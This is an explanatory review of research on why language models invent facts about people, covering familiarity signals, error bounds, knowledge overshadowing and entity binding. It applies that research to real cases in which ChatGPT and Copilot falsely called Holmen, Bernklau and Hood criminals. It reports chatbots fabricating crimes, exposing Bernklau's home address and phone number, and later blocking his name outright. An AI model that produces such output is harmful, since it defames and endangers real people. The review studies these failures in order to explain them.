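In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on 240 invented names and 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranging from obscure to famous. All four model families separated real names from invented ones before they began to answer. In the Bielik and PLLuM models, which have extra training on Polish text, the familiarity signal also rose with visits to the entity's Wikipedia page (correlations of 0.28–0.57). In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 it hardly did (0.11 at most), so a minor Polish novelist and a national celebrity gave similar readings.

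A model can recognize a person's name without having learned any facts about them. The largest Bielik model gave correct answers about only 6% of the least-visited entities, compared with 68% of the most-visited, yet it never abstained. The largest Qwen3 and PLLuM models also never abstained, in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4 did, in 52–64% of its answers about real people but 3% of its answers about real cities. Its developers may have trained it to be careful with biographies.

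*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide when measuring how well models recognise particular people. Some of the models it tested often abstained, while others always produced a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person. Models in the second group answer questions about strangers even when nothing misfires.

Models also invent answers more often for some types of question than for others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 15 types of question about made-up subjects. They measured how well a single fixed formula could convert a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The formula worked well for the country of a landmark and less well for the chief executive of a company. The better it worked for a type of question, the more often the models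 invented an answer instead of abstaining (correlations of 0.58–0.84). The pattern also held in a model with 123 billion parameters. A model might therefore invent a person's country but say it doesn't know their employer, even though the name is equally unfamiliar in both cases. These are correlations, and Lu and colleagues did not ask about crimes.

In a test about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when one of the possible answers was very famous, so fame by itself does not make a model more error-prone. The errors came from associations between a scientist and a particular institution, award or field. This fits the Karpathy case, in which Haiku credited him with a paper from his own field.

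Errors of this kind are also hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to abstain on questions where it had been guessing with little relevant information, and it then abstained on 82% of new questions of that type. When they trained it to abstain on errors that drew on a real association with the subject, it abstained on only 33% of new ones. Guesses made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects, while errors built on real associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular. A person whose name is only somewhat familiar to the model could be the subject of either kind of error, so training it to abstain on unfamiliar names won't necessarily protect someone whose name appeared in news stories in its training data.

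### Do models use these features in ordinary conversations?

Steering can push a feature far beyond its normal range, and the resulting internal state may trigger processes that ordinary questions don't. Che and Li tested whether this had happened with the two Gemma 2 2B features. When they repeated the original experiment, steering the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, and abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

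They also copied feature values from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known names. Gemma abstained about 28 percentage points more often on unknown names than on known ones. Copying the "unknown" feature's value reproduced only 12% of that gap, and copying the "known" feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

Another of their tests used things with two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common name. Che and Li recovered nearly all of that gain by copying the model's entire internal state at the common name into the question with the rare one, but none of it by copying only the "known" feature. The internal state at the name therefore contains the information that helps the model answer, but this feature doesn't carry it.

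Che and Li got better results with a broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, copying it reproduced 27% of the gap and removing it eliminated 61%. The results may be uneven because several parts of a model carry the same information, so the others compensate when researchers remove one.

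Galeone and colleagues found that the same Gemma model's internal states separated real from invented entities perfectly from the fifth layer on, yet the model still invented answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times didn't make it abstain more, and pushing it along the pattern that best separated real from invented entities made it abstain less. A blend of one of their detection patterns and a pattern that promotes words of refusal worked better. With it, the model abstained 73% and 60% of the time on two sets of new questions.

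In Gemma-4-12B, by contrast, Brzezinka could steer abstention almost completely. Making well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes seem familiar lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. These were again artificial interventions, on 42 athletes per group. Brzezinka notes that they don't prove the model's own familiarity signal controls abstention in normal use.

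There is also evidence against the idea that models abstain by default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In all ten, the components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which often failed to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of questions that had no answer. Even amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold didn't eliminate these errors. This looks like the reverse of Haiku, where abstention seems to come first and familiarity removes it.

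The two accounts may both be right. Nguyen and colleagues asked questions that nobody could answer from the information available, such as ones about a passage that didn't contain the answer. They did not test unfamiliar names, and the models came from different developers and were trained differently. But their results are a good reason not to assume that Haiku's default exists in ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

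The best-supported claims are that models carry a signal of how familiar a name is, and that models that abstain at all do so more often about unfamiliar names. The evidence that particular features control this is much weaker. The Haiku experiments also needed unusually large changes, so the same doubt applies to them. Che and Li's tests covered only Gemma, Llama and a very small older model.

### From starting an answer to naming a crime

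A model can start to answer a question about someone it knows little about because its entity recognition misfires. The name may have appeared in a few articles or resemble a better-known one, which could be enough to stop the model from saying "I don't know" even though it has little to recall. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a related risk, finding that models trained on data with stronger spurious correlations abstained less often when asked about people they had no information on.

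A familiar name switching off "I don't know" is only one possible explanation for Holmen's case. ChatGPT gave him several different wrong stories, so it was not abstaining reliably, but it may rarely have abstained about anyone, whether or not the name was familiar.

Neither explanation accounts for the murders. When the researchers increased the "known" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport because the question asked for one. The features affected whether Haiku answered, and the wording of the question determined the kind of answer. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" leaves that open. A model that has begun to reply could make him a footballer, a politician or a murderer, and a signal that the name is familiar doesn't make any of these more likely than the others. The crime must come from somewhere else, such as a news template.

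Most of the experiments measured the start of a reply or a very short answer, so they also provide little evidence about what happens after the first few words. Brzezinka asked "Who is this person?", but requested a single sentence and did not sort the invented biographies by content. In a longer answer, the model may recall a home town correctly and then have to produce a job, a date and an event it has no information about. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, can flag invented names partway through such an answer, but the model itself may not use that information to stop.

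The discarded entities would make a good test. Researchers could take people about whom a model gets exactly one attribute right, ask it for a paragraph on each, and record the "known" and "can't answer" features just before each atomic claim. If the "can't answer" features became active before the false claims and the model made those claims anyway, it would be failing to act on the signal. If those features stayed inactive throughout, one familiar name at the start would have switched off abstention for the whole paragraph.

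## Training experiments: how common stories replace rare facts

A false signal of familiarity could make a model answer a question about an unfamiliar person, but it wouldn't determine what the answer contains. Training experiments are more useful for explaining the content, because researchers control the training text and know which facts the model could have stored. The results suggest two reasons why a true fact about a person might be missing from an answer. The training text may never have contained the fact, so the model guesses, or the text may have contained it, but a more common pattern displaces it when the model answers.

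### Estimating how many people are missing

An estimate devised by Alan Turing is the basis for the prediction that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear only once. Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and that 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those 20 million, which leaves the text with no record of that birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements from the same sources should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

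If a user asks about one of the missing people, the model can only guess the birthday, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. Its expected error rate over all questions is therefore 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%. The model may have stored the birthdays of people who appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on errors for models that generate text without a prompt. OpenAI's technical paper extended the bound to models that answer questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

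error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question, m is the number of possible wrong answers, and the last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, s is 0.2, m is 364 and N is 100 million. If δ is zero, the bound is 18.0%. With a million training examples it would drop to 7.7%, so the 20% rule is a good approximation only for very large amounts of text. The paper also proves that some training algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the bound for that case could not be raised by much.

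The answers to which the model gives more than a 1 in 364 chance should make up the same share of its output as of the training text, for example 70% of both. δ is the difference between the two shares. Ordinary training makes δ small because, if the model gave those answers too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements.

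Several of the other assumptions are unrealistic: the training text contains no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, each correct answer is picked at random from equally likely possibilities, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. OpenAI's researchers expect more errors when the text is less clean or the questions differ from it. The assumption about users matters most for private people, because someone who types their own name into a chatbot is usually much less famous than the people the training text mentions most.

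Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their bound, which lacks such an assumption, becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough.

The bound doesn't apply to errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a base model to make them. Models are notorious for inventing books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many catalogues and reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to store many things besides titles. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people, and the missing-fact explanation fits this error poorly too, because the names on a famous paper probably appear many times in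 the training data.

### Why abstaining models escape

The bound can't apply to all language models, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no factual errors. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this and adds the example of a program that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers and abstains on everything else. According to the paper, the bound covers models that predict text well, which base training produces. A model that makes fewer errors than the bound allows must have a large δ. The paper therefore concludes that confabulation is inevitable only for base models.

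Further training can move a chatbot away from the text it first learned to predict. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less closely afterwards. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that a well-behaved chatbot should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

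They also argue that developers couldn't solve most of the problem by removing errors from the training text and adding examples of abstention. A calibrated base model would then abstain at roughly the rate found in that text. When it didn't abstain, it would still have to guess the birthday of anyone whose date was missing.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, shows how much abstention helps. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Gemma described 58.7% falsely and Llama only 30.0%, because Llama abstained much more often. But abstention can also make a model less useful. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer nearly half the questions. Tests that reward guessing discourage developers from accepting this loss of usefulness.

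For a private person, the bound therefore explains well why a base model would guess, but it explains less well why a finished chatbot does. It also doesn't predict what the guess will be, because it counts each wrong birthday as one error and would count a wrong profession or an invented murder the same way.

### Made-up people and confident answers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how a small model learns about fictional people. They gave each person a unique name and six random attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current home. Software wrote many biographies of each person by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the sentences. The researchers tested what the model knew about each person with templates it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised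 sentence.

The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each city or employer was in the population, without connecting any of them to particular names. Its performance then plateaued while it developed the attention patterns that later let it use a name to find an attribute. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that their details stay the same.

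Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people whose biographies they had left out of training. During the plateau, it spread its probability over the possible answers for these people, as it did for everyone else. If there were 100 equally common cities, each would get about 1%. Soon after the plateau, when the model had begun to recall facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give specific, overconfident wrong answers about people it had not seen. With made-up numbers, it might give 95% to the correct city for someone it had learned about and 40% to one wrong city for someone it had not.

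The model began making confident errors about people absent from its training data as it learned to recall facts about the people included, even though the training text contained no false statements about anyone. It was less confident about the unfamiliar people, so a detector could catch some of these errors. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. Their main model had only 44 million parameters and no post-training to make it abstain from answering. They also don't know which people in the training data influence the answer about an unfamiliar person, although they suggest that the model may have trouble telling similar names apart.

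Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a person mentioned a few times on the web. They trained a model on details about 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 were "celebrities", each eight times as likely to appear as a non-celebrity. The model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities, but got about 50% of the details right for everyone else.

At 50% accuracy, about 97% of the biographies would mix true and false details if each of the six attributes were right or wrong independently of the others. The real share could be much lower, because the model may have learned all six facts about some people and none about others, which could produce the same average. But a model could get a person's birthplace right and their employer wrong simply because it learned one and not the other, even if its training text contained nothing unusual.

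These results also bear on noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its accuracy on people from the earlier training collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data prevented only part of the damage. Further training on people who had been rare in the original text worked much better, raising accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without the same sudden collapse. The damage increased with the number of new people, so correcting one man's biography might do little harm, but correcting thousands this way could introduce errors about other people.

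### When a common pattern displaces a rare fact

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one was in its training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes some of these errors to knowledge overshadowing, in which a more common pattern that matches part of the question displaces the rarer fact that matches all of it. The researchers asked OLMo, a model with public training text, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. The names fit "AI scientists", but the word "female" had little effect on the model's predictions.

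Suppose a question contains a common condition A and a rare condition B. Overshadowing occurs when the model assigns nearly the same probabilities to possible answers with B as without it. Its answer can then combine pieces of two true statements into a false one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning existing models on sets of artificial facts. In one set about locations, for example, five statements might place events in Dubai while a sixth places a company's move in Istanbul. If the model answers "Dubai" for the company, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one. The researchers divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model correctly gave the common answer, then repeated the experiment with higher ratios of common to rare statements.

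| Common facts per rare fact | Llama 2 7B, locations | Llama 2 7B, dates | Pythia 410M, locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 45.7% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 59.4% | 50.4% | 33.6% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 58.8% | 42.6% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 70.5% | 60.0% |

These models already had knowledge from earlier training, which could have affected the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, therefore trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied the ratio of common to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1 and measured how often the rare pattern lost. The results fit a simple formula:

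R = α log(P/P₀)

R is the relative error rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points to R. In the earlier Llama 2 results on locations, the error rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A logarithmic curve through the results at those two ratios predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%.

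The formula can't hold at every ratio, because the relative rate would eventually pass 100%. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1. But within the tested range, the formula predicted new results fairly well. Zhang and colleagues used curves from the random-token experiments to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, that error would mean predicting 46% or 54%.

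Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of formula for the length of the common pattern. They define relative length as the total length of the shared and distinctive parts, divided by the length of the distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count six shared tokens and one distinctive token, "singer", so the relative length is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A model completed this sentence with the politician Kim Jong Un. The longer the shared part was relative to the distinctive part, the more often it determined the model's answer.

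In Schrödinger's well-known thought experiment, a live cat in a sealed box has a 50% chance of surviving. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what would happen if the cat were already dead when it was put in the box. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat would be alive. When the question described the contents of the box at greater length, still including a dead cat, it answered 50%. This is only one example, but it shows how a familiar story can displace a detail stated in the question.

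They also report that overshadowing increases with model size, following a formula of the same form, in models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for this is less convincing. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average error rate in the Pythia family rose only from 77.3% for the smallest model to 82.1% for one about 17 times larger. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest model made slightly more errors than the larger one. Today's chatbots are much larger than any of these models, and larger models store more facts about individuals, which could offset the effect.

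There is good evidence that at least some of the displaced facts are still in the model. Zhang and colleagues hid one word of a question at a time and checked whether the model's predictions changed. If hiding a word barely changed them, that word was probably the overshadowed condition. The researchers then reduced the probability of answers the model favoured without that word. This raised Llama 2's accuracy on questions about dates from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training.

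Overshadowing could have contributed to the answer about Holmen only if ChatGPT had stored some true facts about his life for a common story to displace. If it had stored none, it was guessing, and the bound for facts seen only once is more relevant. In both cases, the answer's content would come from common patterns in the training text.

### How one phrase leads to the next

The news template is a common pattern of this kind. Its form appears thousands of times in the training data, but most of the facts in any one report appear only once or twice, so a model can write a convincing crime report with the wrong facts.

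The answer about Holmen describes him as a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event". The claim that he gained attention makes it unlikely that the answer will go on to describe an ordinary private life, and the words "tragic event" make a football career or a company appointment unlikely too. The likely continuations are mostly about accidents, disasters and killings. The answer has not yet accused Holmen of anything, and he could still be a victim, a rescuer or a bereaved relative.

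A report of a tragedy usually identifies the victims early. In the answer, Holmen has two young sons, identified by age, who die in a pond in Trondheim in December 2020. At this point, the story could still be about a drowning accident.

The accusation follows from what the answer has already said. Two boys are dead, and the text is about their father. It could continue with his grief or a campaign for safer ponds. A murder conviction would also fit, and it would explain why the text is about him. Once the text mentions a murder conviction in Norway, a 21-year sentence is easy to predict, as is the remark that this is the maximum penalty. The remaining details, a shocked community and wide media coverage, often come near the end of such reports.

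Some made-up probabilities show how this could produce an accusation that would be very unlikely from the name alone. Suppose that 20% of answers about an unknown Norwegian start by explaining why he became known, and 10% of those mention a tragedy. Suppose also that children die in 10% of the tragedies, and that the father killed them in 30% of those stories. The chance of a murdering father is then

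0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. After the words "tragic event" it is 3%, and after the deaths of the boys it is 30%. Sampling will occasionally produce an unlikely phrase near the start, and what follows may then be quite ordinary for a text of that type. Models also tend to elaborate on errors that are already in the text.

The length effect could make this worse. Suppose Holmen's name takes up eight tokens and the rest of the question takes up three. The relative length is then (3 + 8)/8, or about 1.4. After another 60 tokens of crime story, it is about 9. If the law also applies to words the model has generated, the name should have less and less influence as the story continues. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and repeating the name in the answer would weaken the effect.

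Nobody outside OpenAI can check the real probabilities, so this account is an inference from the order of the words. That order may be misleading. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude can select a rhyming word before it writes the line leading up to it. ChatGPT could likewise have selected the murder before any word of its answer revealed it.

### Why the story might be a crime

A template explains how the story continues, but not why the story is about a crime, since a biography could follow many other templates. One hypothesis is that private people get into the news mainly through crimes and accidents, while politicians and athletes appear for all sorts of reasons. Journalists usually introduce a previously unknown person because that person has done something or something has happened to them. A request to explain an unfamiliar name might therefore make a story about a crime or accident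 more probable.

None of these training experiments tested this inference. They used random tokens, artificial facts and harmless biographies, and did not measure how often a model invents crimes. To support the inference, researchers would first need to establish what share of news reports about private people concern crimes and accidents, and then show that this share affects what a model writes about strangers.

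OLMo would be a good model for the first part because its training text is public. Researchers could take several thousand names that appear only once or twice and sort the passages by subject. As well as crime reports, local newspapers print obituaries, wedding notices, amateur sports results and charity fundraising stories, and websites list staff and company directors. Quite possibly, only a small minority of the passages would be about crimes.

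For the second part, researchers could adapt the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used by adding a sentence about why each person became known. Suppose 5% of the celebrities and 50% of the rarely mentioned people became known for a crime, and each group supplies half of the biographies. A model that had learned only the overall share would attribute crimes to about 27.5% of strangers. If the model instead treated strangers like rarely mentioned people, as the hypothesis predicts, the figure would be closer to 50%.

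There is another reason to expect too many invented crimes, even if most people enter the news in other ways. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give sentences like this a reasonable probability, because people write them, but any that it makes up will almost certainly be false. Sentences about convictions have the same problem. Journalists report convictions, but hardly anybody publishes a statement that a particular vet has never stolen from a charity. The training text therefore contains many sentences about people's convictions and few saying that someone has none, although most people have never been convicted.

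This may also explain why models usually answered "0" when Staufer and Morehouse asked how many victims a person had, yet can invent a crime in a biography. Biographies mention victims mainly when there are some, because there is no reason to mention them in a biography that isn't about a crime.

Chatbots can cause harm even if crimes aren't the most common story they invent. If a million people ask a chatbot about themselves and get an invented biography, and 2% of those biographies follow the pattern of a crime report, 20,000 people will read that they are criminals. The few known answers about Holmen fit this weaker version of the hypothesis better than the claim that an unknown name usually leads to a crime story, since chatbots had also described him as a politician and a company CEO.

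## Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood: a reporter and a whistleblower described as criminals

Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood both had well-documented connections to the real crimes that chatbots falsely attributed to them. Bernklau had reported on the trials, and Hood had alerted the authorities. By contrast, nobody has found a real crime behind ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

### Martin Bernklau and Microsoft Copilot

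Bernklau is a German journalist who covered trials in Tübingen for decades and writes a culture blog. In 2024 he typed his name and "Tübingen" into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen/Calw district who had confessed in court to abusing children. Other answers called him an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024), in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*, quote Bernklau's explanation: "They were all court cases I wrote about."

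Copilot also gave Bernklau's real address and telephone number, with directions to his home. These details are too specific to be lucky guesses. Copilot's mention of Tübingen is weaker evidence that it had information about him, because he had typed the name himself.

A television report, which the video company alugha has transcribed in English, includes a second false biography. This one describes Bernklau as a 37-year-old drug addict from another town who had escaped from custody and taken a hostage. He can't have been both 54 and 37, so at least one age was wrong and may have belonged to a defendant. Copilot seems to have attached his name to other people's life stories as well as their crimes.

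Copilot made a similar mistake about a play. The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) reports that Bernklau's blog mentioned "Totmacher", a play about the serial killer Fritz Haarmann, and that Copilot named Bernklau as the play's author. Copilot can therefore confuse a person who writes about something with the person responsible for it even when it isn't accusing anyone of a crime.

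The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* dates the incident to 16 August 2024. But Bernklau told The Register that Copilot's answers about him had been changing for three months, so he probably saw the first ones in the spring or early summer.

### Microsoft's response and Bernklau's legal efforts

After Bernklau complained, the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, which promised to delete the false content. The accusations disappeared for three days and then came back. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action". It also referred the television reporters to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers.

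Once the story was public, Copilot began to answer that an AI system had falsely labelled Bernklau a criminal. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Microsoft had engineered this reply. Copilot could also have simply retrieved the news coverage, since The Decoder got a similar answer from Perplexity, another company's search chatbot. By November 2024, Bernklau found that Copilot and ChatGPT blocked his name. The block stops the accusations but also prevents anyone from using the chatbots to find his articles, which was what he had originally wanted to check.

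Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges over the accusations against Bernklau because no real person had written them. He told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that Microsoft did not react to his lawyer's cease-and-desist demand. The lawyer also warned that a lawsuit could take years and cost a great deal without achieving anything. In *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, a report for the German broadcaster DW on 4 May 2026, Ibrahim (2026) still described Bernklau's attempt at legal action as initially unsuccessful.

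At the end of that month, a Munich court decided that AI-generated search summaries count as the operator's own statements, according to *German Court Holds Search Engines Liable for AI-Generated Errors* (2026). If other courts follow the ruling, people in Bernklau's position may find it easier to sue, but it doesn't resolve the prosecutors' objection that a crime needs a human author.

Correcting the source material wouldn't help, because Bernklau's articles were presumably accurate. Heise points out that Copilot's inference would still have been wrong even if it had named the articles as its sources.

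### Brian Hood and ChatGPT

Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He told the authorities, and the Supreme Court of Victoria later commended his courage, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024). By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Members of the public warned him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the people guilty of the bribery.

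*Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that ChatGPT produced an account in which Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and gone to prison. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that the account gave his sentence as 30 months. He said some of its five or six paragraphs were "absolutely correct" about names, dates and places, which he found especially disturbing.

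Even parts of the false account may have had a real basis. The scandal led to criminal charges and guilty pleas, so ChatGPT may have attributed someone else's plea to Hood. Nobody has publicly traced the 30-month sentence to a real defendant. Sands says the false answer came in response to a question about Hood's role in the scandal. If users worded it that way, they had already connected him with the bribery, and ChatGPT only had to supply the role.

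Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step in an Australian defamation claim. He told The Courier that OpenAI ignored the notice at first and then relied on its disclaimer that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. OpenAI later corrected how the newer version of ChatGPT described his role and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past.

Reports differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, wrote that OpenAI had settled a lawsuit and that Hood's lawyer confirmed that the company had agreed to remove the false content. But Gizmodo Australia quotes Hood as saying, "I did not launch court action." Probably OpenAI agreed to the removal before any lawsuit, and Hood went no further. He gave cost as a major reason. The corrections had also reduced the damages he could expect,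 and he thought it would be hard to prove how many people had read the claims.

### A real connection with the wrong role

A made-up court report shows how little text can separate a reporter from a criminal:

> **Three years for animal charity thief**
>
> By Henrik Vasslow
>
> Colin Dray, 54, admitted stealing £40,000 from an animal charity in Pellinsea. Judge Mira Oakes sent him to prison for three years. The charity's vet, Odile Marrowby, had alerted the police.

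| Name | Words that establish the role | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Henrik Vasslow | "By", under the headline | Wrote the report |
| Colin Dray | "admitted stealing" | Stole the money |
| Mira Oakes | "Judge", "sent him to prison" | Sentenced Dray |
| Odile Marrowby | "had alerted the police" | Reported the theft |

Suppose a system discards these words and records only which names and events appear together. It then links all four people equally to the theft and the three years in prison, and it has no record that Vasslow wrote the report. Crime reports usually give most of their space to the accused, so if someone asks who Vasslow is, the news template makes "thief" a likely answer.

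The error gets worse as the reporter writes more. If Vasslow has covered 300 trials and Dray appears in three reports, Vasslow's name has appeared beside crimes a hundred times as often as Dray's, and beside many different crimes. This would explain why Copilot gave Bernklau several incompatible criminal histories, while the reported accusations against Hood all concerned one scandal.

A byline is also an unusually weak clue that someone is a journalist. Readers know that Vasslow is one only from the article's layout. Software that converts a web page to plain text may remove the line breaks and leave "animal charity thief By Henrik Vasslow". The word "by" can also introduce an offender, as in "theft by an employee", and so can the German "von", which German newspapers use in bylines. Nobody has shown that this confused Copilot, but an experimenter could easily test it by replacing "By Henrik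 Vasslow" with "Our reporter Henrik Vasslow writes".

Hood's role is much harder to miss, because articles about the scandal describe in full sentences how he exposed it. His case suggests that a model can get a person's role wrong even when the text states it clearly.

### Matching people with facts in the same text

If Copilot retrieved Bernklau's articles, it had to work out who had done what from the text in its input. Researchers call this matching of people with their attributes "entity binding". *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied it by giving models pairs of sentences, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and another saying that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asking which city one of them lived in.

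They found that the model marks a person and the matching country with a shared binding ID, a pattern that it adds to its internal states for both:

state at "Alice" = pattern for Alice + name marker 1

state at "France" = pattern for France + country marker 1

Bob and Thailand get the second pair of markers. In LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers for France and Thailand without changing the words. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they also swapped the markers for Alice and Bob, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. When they made the markers for two people very similar, accuracy in a smaller LLaMA model fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two.

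So models have a way to keep two people's attributes apart, which works almost perfectly in simple texts but less well in longer ones. Earlier work, including *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), found that models use the order of statements to match people with attributes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves pie". It found that the order signal is precise at the beginning and end of a list but imprecise in the middle, where it often points to a neighbouring statement.

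Models supplement the position signal with two more precise ones, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. A formula combining all three reproduced Gemma 2 2B's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. But when the researchers put about 10,000 tokens of filler between the statements, the signal based on the question's word weakened and the position signal almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list.

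A search that returns several trial reports could produce an input like this, with many names and offences. If the signal is blurred, the model might then give one person the age or crime of somebody mentioned a few lines away. These experiments measured how models responded when researchers replaced their internal states, so they don't show how often a model makes this mistake without that intervention. They also used statements in which everyone has the same relation to something, whereas several people in a court report can each have a different relation to the same theft.

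In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied roles more directly. "The mayor exposed the banker" and "The banker exposed the mayor" have the same grammar but swap who exposed whom. In four models, the overall similarity between the internal states for two sentences depended on their grammar but not on whether the same person acted in both. People comparing sentences did take the roles into account. But some attention heads tracked the roles reliably. The models could therefore extract who exposed whom, but this information influenced their internal states less than it influences human judgments.

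### When frequent pairings override the correct fact

Hood's case probably involved recall, because the ordinary version of ChatGPT didn't search the web in early 2023. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how seeing two words together many times affects what a model recalls. They used four models of up to 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. For thousands of facts, such as where a person was born, they counted how many training documents contained both the subject and each possible answer.

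The largest model, GPT-J, gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. Mitchell's name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. That share was 15% for errors where the right answer appeared in very roughly half of the documents about the subject, and 95% where it appeared in about 1%.

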